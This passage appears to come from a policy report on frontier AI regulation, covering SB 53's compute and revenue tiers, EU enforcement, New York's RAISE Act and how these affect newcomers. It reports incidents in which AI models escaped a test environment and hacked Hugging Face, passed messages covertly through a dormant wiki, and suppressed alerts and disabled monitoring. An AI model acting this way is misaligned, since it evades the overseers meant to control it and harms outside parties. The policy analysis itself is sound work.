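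The Commission is responding to particular incidents that each company had disclosed, so these plans are weak evidence that the rule burdens incumbents and leaves newcomers alone. Companies with the most capable agents are more likely to have such incidents, so regulators would probably look at incumbents first under almost any safety law. The AI Office also has only about 40 safety staff, which gives it reason to start with the largest risks.

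A newcomer pays the routine costs of compliance even if the AI Office never contacts it, and a fine on OpenAI would not show how large those costs are. The Commission's FAQ says that small and medium-sized businesses receive "special consideration" when authorities set penalties, which might lower the €15 million maximum for them.

The investigations could still affect newcomers because they raise a legal question. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes doubts about whether the act covers models that escape during testing. The act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and its definition of a GPAI model excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. Some lawyers argue that these provisions put the incidents outside the Commission's authority, but Bloomberg's sources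 said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading of the act, since they expect a provider to begin assessing systemic risk when the main pre-training run starts.

An incumbent already has models on the EU market, so it pays for compliance whether or not the act applies to internal tests. If the act does apply to them, a newcomer training its first large model must pay for risk assessment and secure test environments with investors' money, months before it earns any revenue. If the exemption covers those tests, the newcomer can put off part of the cost until it is ready to sell.

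## California's SB 53: a compute line combined with a revenue test

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 drops SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and mostly requires companies to disclose how they manage risk.

The law tries to put the exemption hypothesis into practice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" among its aims. The Legislature also concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require a further law.

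### Two tiers of duties

The act applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Subject | Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Large frontier developer |
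|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts about the model and its uses | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The same |
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
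| Risks from using its own models internally | Not required | Send summaries of assessments to the state, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff, who must know their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty in the act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Most companies publish nearly all of this when they launch a product, and the act allows them to include the report in a longer document such as a model card. If the report took 40 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, it would cost $8,000, less than 0.01 percent of the cost of a 10^26 run at the October 2026 price.

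A small developer would rarely have an incident to report. The law's definition of an incident covers deaths and injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control over the model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

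Companies in the upper tier have much heavier duties. Each must have a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could be catastrophic, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company chooses its own precautions, but the act requires it to follow the framework.

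Writing a framework is largely a fixed cost, but only companies in the upper tier have to write one, and the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. A newcomer above the compute threshold can wait until its revenue is high enough to put it in the upper tier.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no report would still break the law, but the act sets no fine for it. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general might try suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue a developer in either tier and ask the court for legal fees.

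### Which operations count

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer is covered even though neither stage reaches the threshold alone. The act does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data, which the EU guidelines count, or compute used for abandoned runs.

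The wording is harder to interpret for a newcomer that modifies another company's model. The definition of a frontier model seems to add the original developer's compute to the newcomer's. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that whether a company has duties depends on its own compute.

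If a startup used 6 × 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 1.2 × 10^26, the result would be above the threshold. But the startup itself would have used less than a thousandth of the necessary compute, so on this reading it would have no duties under SB 53. It would have to spend about $143 million on computing to become a frontier developer. Under the EU guidelines, it would take on provider duties once its fine-tuning used a third of the original compute, or 4 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $57 million. A court could still read the California text differently.

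### The California Report on thresholds

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI policy. One was Fei-Fei Li, who had warned that SB 1047 might protect large companies. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), does not endorse or oppose any bill. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises lawmakers to choose them to fit a rule's purpose. It also recommends a way of updating thresholds that could change the number or, if compute stopped being useful, replace it with another measure.

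The report considers thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of making the model (such as training compute), the model's performance, and the model's impact (such as how many people use it). It cautions against general tests of a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model and a very large company may not build any. Among measures of cost, the report favors training compute, but for most purposes it suggests combining compute with another measure. Risks found in testing and real-world impact are closer to what policymakers care about, but they are harder to measure and are unknown before training.

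SB 53 follows this advice in part. Its revenue test measures the developer's size but applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so a large retailer with no AI model is unaffected. The design also resembles advice from LawAI, a legal think tank, which told the working group that compute thresholds work best alongside exemptions and tiered requirements. However, LawAI also called capability tests "a particularly promising complement", and SB 53 does not use a model's abilities or number of users to decide who is covered.

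### From $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that turned the bill into a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. At that point, it defined a "large developer" by compute alone and, like SB 1047, had no revenue test.

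The revenue test came a week later, in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The committee proposed counting a developer as large only if it also had annual revenue of at least $100 million, to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups". It also wanted some stricter rules, including annual outside audits from 2030.

By September the revenue threshold was $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists this among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The September version also dropped the audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and no longer applied the duties to a covered company's smaller models. But it gave some duties to developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July proposal would have exempted. The table shows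 how this affects three hypothetical companies, all of which have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Annual revenue | Bill in early July | Committee's July proposal | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Full duties | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties |
| $1 billion | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The company with $300 million in revenue gained most, since it now avoids the framework and the quarterly summaries. The final act is slightly worse than the July proposal for the smallest company, but it adds only a short report, incident reporting and some whistleblower rules.

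The legislature also dropped a provision in the July text that would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 onward. Investors had feared a similar power in SB 1047, though the July text already barred the attorney general from bringing in less well-resourced developers without new legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final act instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, which alone can change either threshold.

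Anthropic, which had partly supported SB 1047, supported the bill. Two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it, and three others, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose it unless lawmakers amended it further. The committee warned that some of these groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, so they may have been opposing a stricter version than the one that passed.

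California has since adopted what the governor's office describes as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These standards could make it easier for a future legislature to restore the audit duty that was dropped from SB 53.

### Who is in the lower tier?

A newcomer would first come under SB 53 in the lower tier, which covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations in training but have revenue of no more than $500 million. It is unclear whether any company has entered this tier yet.

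xAI shows how narrow the lower tier is. Outside estimates put the training compute of Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, above 10^26 operations. Its own AI sales that year were well below $500 million, but in March 2025 it merged with the social network X, whose revenue is in the billions. Because SB 53 includes affiliates' revenue in the total, xAI was in the upper tier from the day the law took effect.

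An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large technology company from avoiding the higher tier by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. A minority investment does not normally amount to control, so a startup can take money from Google and stay in the lower tier, but it would move up if Google bought it.

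The companies most likely to fall in the lower tier are startups that have raised a lot of money but sold little. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product. At the October 2026 price, that would pay for about 20 training runs at 10^26 operations, though the company had not disclosed how much compute it used. If it crossed the threshold, it would immediately have to report incidents to California and protect whistleblowers, but its report on the model would not be due until release.

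If no developer is above the compute threshold but below the revenue cutoff, then the compute threshold, not the revenue test, has so far exempted newcomers from the heavier duties. The revenue test would begin to protect them later, when more small companies can afford to train at that scale.

### Telling whether a model is covered

A developer can work out its position under the act fairly easily. It can estimate compute from its training plan, as long as it keeps adding the compute it uses for later improvements. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a company knows its tier each January once it has closed its books. If its revenue first exceeds $500 million during 2027, the heavier duties begin on 1 January 2028. It has up to a year after passing that figure to write a framework, but only a few weeks if it does so in December. The act provides no further grace period.

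Outsiders have much less information. The basic report's seven items do not include training compute, and SB 53 does not require developers to register. If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training text, anyone can apply the standard formula. Otherwise, outsiders have to guess from the number of chips and the length of the run. If such an estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, any model estimated to have used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations could be on either side of the threshold.

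Listed companies publish their revenue, but outsiders often know a private company's revenue only from leaks or from what it tells investors. If a startup publishes no report, outsiders therefore may not be able to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law. Bunching is also hard to detect, because a company that deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 operations would be visible only if it disclosed its compute.

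### The first year

Anthropic published a framework written for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

By September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of at least three violations of the law that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published none of these ratings for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis of its safety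 work. It had assessed the models under that policy and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk.

The accusation looks strongest on loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment of that risk. For cyberattacks, by contrast, OpenAI can argue that it did the assessment and published it under another heading. But the Midas Project is a campaigning group, and no court has ruled on its claims. Its review of one company is also a poor guide to how complete other companies' reports were.

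If the accusation is right, cost is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI could easily afford to rate a model on four scales. The penalty would also be a weak deterrent. Three violations at the maximum would cost $3 million, which is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that has just reached the upper tier and a much smaller share for OpenAI. The dispute also suggests that a newcomer to that tier could limit its burden with a short framework that makes few promises. Companies choose their own commitments, and such a framework is cheaper to write and harder to violate.

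The documents that SB 53 requires would not show what compliance costs, but there is some indirect evidence that incumbents do not find compliance burdensome. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked the state in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. A company struggling with the existing duties would probably not ask for more. If the legislature applied such monitoring to both tiers, newcomers would have to pay for it before they had a product to sell.

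California's first big lawsuit over frontier AI safety relies on laws other than SB 53, at least on its face. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into another company's systems. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued on 15 November, and the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

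The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law and public nuisance law. An unfair competition claim can be based on a violation of another statute, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, so SB 53 may still become relevant to the case.

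Neither of the cited laws has a compute threshold or a revenue test. A startup that trained a model with 10^25 operations and let it attack someone's computers could face the same kind of suit. SB 53 therefore spares newcomers paperwork but does not shield them from liability. One such lawsuit could cost a small company far more than a safety framework would.

### The review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. On its web page about the review, the department invited anyone to submit comments before 1 June 2026. The department can only recommend changes, so neither threshold will move unless the legislature passes another law.

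Under the criteria the act gives the department, a developer should be able to tell before training whether a definition covers it, and the test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders. These criteria favor compute over performance tests but count somewhat against the revenue test, at least for private companies. The department must also follow any definition in federal law that is consistent with the act's purposes, so a federal decision to lower the threshold to 10^25 could influence California's.

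The review must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models at the frontier. As with the EU's threshold, this is a reason to raise the 10^26 threshold as models grow, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites better algorithms as a reason not to. A lower threshold would cover more newcomers, but most of them would face only the light duties as long as the revenue test remains. California can therefore lower its compute threshold with much less burden on small companies than the EU could.

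Two reports from late 2026 support the law's general approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written by John Bailey for a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, also co-led the California Report and has since joined Anthropic, so the Carnegie report is not entirely independent of either.

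The meaning of "well-resourced" may be the most important question in the review for newcomers. The act requires the department to keep the upper tier aimed at well-resourced developers, and a startup with $3 billion in cash fits that description regardless of its sales. The legislature could add a test based on money raised or spent on computing, which would bring the richest startups under the safety framework rules before they had any revenue to cover the cost.

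## Leading models trained below 10^26, and the incident the California law missed

SB 53 depends on the assumption that training a frontier model takes more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish thinks outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs.

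California's SB 53 had already shown one sign of being too narrow in July, when it apparently did not require OpenAI to report a serious incident. The cause was more likely the law's definition of an incident than its compute threshold, which McCandlish blames for this as well.

### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish gave no figure for any single model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, and therefore reinforcement learning. It is still unclear whether Anthropic's count for a new version of a model includes the compute used to train the version it was built from. If a model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and Anthropic later trained it further with another 3 × 10^25, SB 53 would count both, putting the new version above the threshold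 at 1.1 × 10^26. A company that counted only the new training for each release would put both versions below the threshold.

Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the large Mythos and Fable models and Opus 5.5 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, while several earlier Opus models used less. Nesov had previously put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, assuming 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The revised guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens. By the standard formula (6 × active parameters × tokens), that is 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

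The new figure is also a guess, but it is about a quarter of the old one. Someone who follows training compute closely can therefore be wrong by much more than a factor of two, which makes SB 53's threshold even harder for outsiders to check. If other developers are as efficient as Anthropic, Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 may also be too high.

McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the research on algorithms, abilities could improve faster without much larger training runs. McCandlish still considers compute important, but wants regulators to look at a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single run. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported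 SB 53, and since June has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and KQED reported that the other was a more capable model OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could be because of the models' training compute, because one of them was unreleased, or because the law defines a reportable incident too narrowly.

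McCandlish's explanation is that both models fell below the compute threshold. This is legally possible because SB 53 requires developers to report only incidents involving frontier models, not every model they train. If both models used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, however large its revenue. McCandlish may be right, but there is no public evidence for this. OpenAI, like its rivals, keeps its training compute secret, and McCandlish concedes that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures.

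The fact that one model was unreleased is a weaker explanation. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it releases the model, but it has to report incidents whether or not the model has been released. The law may not cover some unfinished models, since a model partway through training may not have used 10^26 operations yet, even if its developer intends to exceed that number.

The break-in probably wouldn't have met the definition of a "critical safety incident" anyway. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the legal think tank LawAI, examines the four kinds of incident that developers must report. Three require actual harm, but the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

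That leaves the category for models that deceive their developer, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena found each of them doubtful:

- The model must have used deception. The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to finish their task, and it was not publicly known whether they tried to hide this.
- It must have happened outside a test designed to provoke that behavior. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, but apparently did not design the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
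- It must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest to establish, because a break-in with limited damage is a long way from mass casualties.

They concluded that SB 53 arguably did not require a report, and that any report it did require could have been little more than a date and a short summary. They also object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has grown, until someone investigates. The law therefore does not require a company to report a possible incident until the company has established those facts.

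*California SB 53* (2025) lists a model evading its developer's control as one of the ways a catastrophe could happen. The developer must report such an escape only if it hurts someone, causes damage on a catastrophic scale, or fits the deception category.

This explanation holds even if both models used far more than 10^26 operations, so the definition is the likelier cause, though the threshold may also have excluded the incident. If the models used less than 10^26, a better definition alone would not make a similar incident reportable, and if they used more, a lower threshold would make no difference.

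### The same incident under EU law

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act, though future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

Two differences from California's law make this plausible. First, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is below SB 53's compute threshold but well above the EU's. Second, the EU's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes from Article 3(49), includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and it has no $1 billion minimum. A theft of customers' personal data might therefore qualify, though KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether Hugging Face had lost any such data. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in full,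 sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches.

The main objection is that the Article 55 duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI blamed the break-in chiefly on a research model it had never released (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The objection is weaker if OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU, since that model also took part. As with the planned investigations, much depends on whether the Commission's authority extends to tests inside a company.

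OpenAI also filed a report with the Commission about an earlier case, in which its agents had spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. TNW notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover, so the duty to report did little until someone else noticed. Monitoring its models closely enough to know when to file a report could cost a newcomer a lot, though the filing itself costs very little. A company that does not monitor its models saves that money and may never find anything to report.

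### What California may change

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, links the request to the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier. OpenAI proposed extending the law to models in training or evaluation, and it also proposed a definition of a serious incident. According to Constantin, the definition would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It would not require injury or a minimum amount of damage.

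That definition fits the Hugging Face incident closely but leaves out problems inside a developer's own systems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face incident was, but it would not count under OpenAI's proposal unless it also threatened an outsider's data. As Constantin describes it, the request also concerned only frontier models, so a developer whose model finished training at 8 × 10^25 operations would still not have to report anything.

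Newsom responded by signing the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, which gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The agency had to consider placing independent auditors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, having outsiders verify the documents that developers file, and requiring a "kill switch". It also had to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control like those reported that summer. The order does not mention the compute threshold, which suggests that the governor's office thought the definition of an incident was the problem.

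The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) lists its main recommendations. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, which now choose their own. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design AI. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. None of the main recommendations is a new compute threshold.

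Which companies the new rules would cover matters more to newcomers. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and independent testing at all stages of training, development and deployment. Read literally, this would include companies whose training compute is far below any threshold so far. If an audit cost $1 million a year, it would equal 0.7 percent of the cost of one training run at 10^26 operations, 7 percent at 10^25 and about 70 percent at 10^24, at the October 2026 transaction price. The legislature may well limit the audits to larger companies, as the September order did when it discussed placing auditors in laboratories.

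The report also recommends a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A small company that had to buy audits might recover some of the surcharge through cheaper computing. A startup exempt from audits could use the service without paying the surcharge.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with them from January on the recommendations.

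### Duties on a model and duties on a company

If leading models are trained below the threshold, incumbents escape some duties along with newcomers. Which ones they escape depends on whether a duty applies to the model or to the company. Under SB 53, training one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer, and the definition has no time limit. The table shows what happens when a large company that once crossed the threshold trains its next model with 8 × 10^25 operations.

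| Duty in SB 53 | Applies because of | For the new, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's status and revenue | The company must keep its framework, but need not extend it to this model |
| Whistleblower protection | The company's status | Continues |
| Report at release | The model's compute | Not required |
| Critical incident reports | The model's compute | Not required |
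| Summaries of risks from internal use | The company's status and revenue, for its frontier models | Not required |

The legislature chose this result through a late amendment listed in the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis. If the legislature restored coverage of a large developer's smaller models, incumbents that had once crossed the threshold would have to report on later models of any size, while newcomers that had never crossed it would stay exempt.

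Anthropic probably gains little money from the exclusion. It said "most" of its models were below the threshold, so at least one was probably above it, and the company has to maintain its safety framework either way. Leaving out one release report saves $8,000, by the rough estimate used for SB 53's basic report, plus whatever a large developer would spend summarizing its risk assessments. The public loses more than Anthropic gains, because nobody outside the company has a right to see those summaries for a model that may be among the most capable in the world.

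A company that has never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, even if its revenue is $10 billion. If an efficient newcomer can reach the frontier with 7 × 10^25 operations, it can grow into an incumbent without having to write a safety framework. This helps entry, but it goes well beyond the legislature's aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

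A compute threshold could put newcomers without the most efficient training methods at a disadvantage to the leaders. Nesov estimates that algorithmic improvements available in 2026 let developers match models trained with about three times as much compute. Suppose an incumbent uses these improvements to train a leading model with 8 × 10^25 operations, for about $114 million. A newcomer without them would need 2.4 × 10^26 operations to match it, costing about $343 million. Only the newcomer's model would exceed the 10^26 threshold, even though the two models would be equally capable.

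In California this would do the newcomer little harm, because the revenue test would leave it with only the light duties. A law with the same compute threshold but no revenue test would impose its full cost on the less efficient company. Even then, the extra $229 million for computing would be a much larger obstacle than the hypothetical $5 million for compliance.

Any advantage newcomers gain from their rivals' compliance costs shrinks when the rivals' models also fall below the threshold. The greater risk for newcomers is that legislators will respond by lowering the threshold, perhaps to 10^25, which costs a tenth as much to reach. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. A lower compute threshold carries that risk unless legislators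 pair it with a test of revenue or ability.

### Efficiency or avoidance?

Anthropic says it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. The available evidence favors that explanation, though not conclusively, over the possibility that it keeps its models below 10^26 to avoid SB 53.

Anthropic would gain very little by training below the threshold to avoid the rule. If it has ever crossed the threshold, it must have a framework even if its later models stay below it. By McCandlish's account, some of the models also used much less than 10^26. A company that only wanted to escape the rule would stop just below the threshold, since a model trained with 3 × 10^25 is less capable than one trained with 9.9 × 10^25 and both are exempt.

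Anthropic also does not seem to have avoided the EU's threshold. McCandlish expects a 10^25 line to bring more Claude models under regulation, so some of them presumably used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU's duties are heavier than California's. This is only modest evidence, because a leading developer would lose far more capability by staying below 10^25 than by staying below 10^26, and the Commission could designate its model anyway.

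Anthropic's request for a lower threshold is harder to interpret. A company staying below 10^26 to avoid regulation would be unlikely to publicize that and then ask to be regulated. McCandlish says the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But Anthropic can afford to comply, and an incumbent that wanted to burden smaller rivals might make the same request.

Anthropic could also have kept its models small for commercial reasons. A model with half as many active parameters needs about half as much arithmetic per token, so it costs less to run for customers. The low figures could also partly reflect how the company counts compute. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from the much larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute could be modest because Anthropic had already used a great deal of compute on Mythos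 5. A developer might also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention.

The best evidence would be a figure for each model's training compute and the method used to count it. Several models between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 would suggest avoidance, while an even spread between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 would not. Training plans would also help, especially if they showed that the company had intended to use more compute and stopped a run early. Some models Anthropic released in early 2026 were probably in training before Newsom signed SB 53. If those used as little compute as later ones, the law is unlikely to be the reason for the low compute.

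On the same day as McCandlish's statement, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the data needed to test the efficiency explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) charts the company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The loss falls over time, but the chart does not show how much compute each model used. If Anthropic added that, outsiders could see whether newer models predict text better than older ones trained with the same compute, as they should if the algorithms have improved. They would still miss any gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not include.

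A change in the law would provide another test of whether developers limit training compute to stay below the threshold. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, and developers that had been training models at 2 × 10^25 began releasing models trained at 9 × 10^24, better algorithms alone would be a poor explanation for the drop.

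## New York and Illinois: from a distillation clause to registration and audits

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, about three months before Newsom signed SB 53. It used the same 10^26 threshold but imposed duties on companies based on how much they had spent on compute. A clause about cheap models distilled from expensive ones seemed to threaten newcomers. Before the act took effect, the legislature replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 and added a yearly audit.

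### The act as passed in 2025

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a "frontier model" as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, much as in SB 1047, or a model made from such a model by "knowledge distillation" at a compute cost above $5 million. Only the final training run counted, at average published cloud prices. At the two October 2026 prices for an H100, $5 million buys between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly half the EU threshold.

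The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety protocol, publish a version of it, put appropriate safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early draft also required outside evaluation, but the version the legislature passed did not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports fierce opposition to that requirement.

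Accredited colleges and universities were not large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. But anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights to a frontier model became its large developer, so a spin-off company that bought a university's model outright would have had all the duties of a large developer from the first day, however little it had spent on compute.

### A newcomer that distills

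Suppose a startup spends $8 million on compute to train a small model on the outputs of an incumbent's largest model, and the small model performs about as well. If the incumbent's model passed both the 10^26 and the $100 million tests, the startup's model would also have been a frontier model under the 2025 text. But the act imposed duties only on large developers, and the startup would not have been one, because it would have spent only $8 million on frontier models. It would have had to train 13 such models before the law applied to it.

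The act covered smaller models only if they cost at least $5 million to build, were distilled copies of a covered model, and came from a developer that had spent more than $100 million. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the free-market think tank Reason Foundation, left out the last two conditions.

The definition of distillation was also fairly narrow, covering supervised learning that used a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A newcomer that used an incumbent's model only to grade answers during reinforcement learning could have argued that this was not distillation. The larger model also had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, which, by McCandlish's account, would rule out most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

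The clause could still have covered a newcomer that bought all the rights to a distilled frontier model, or that distilled one after paying for a $100 million run of its own. But it would have mattered most to incumbents. A company that spent $150 million on a large model and $8 million on distilling a cheaper version for customers would have needed a protocol, safeguards and test records for both. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly by distillation from Mythos 5, which would make it this kind of product. So the clause would have closed a gap that SB 53 leaves open, while adding almost no burden for startups.

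### The change to a revenue test

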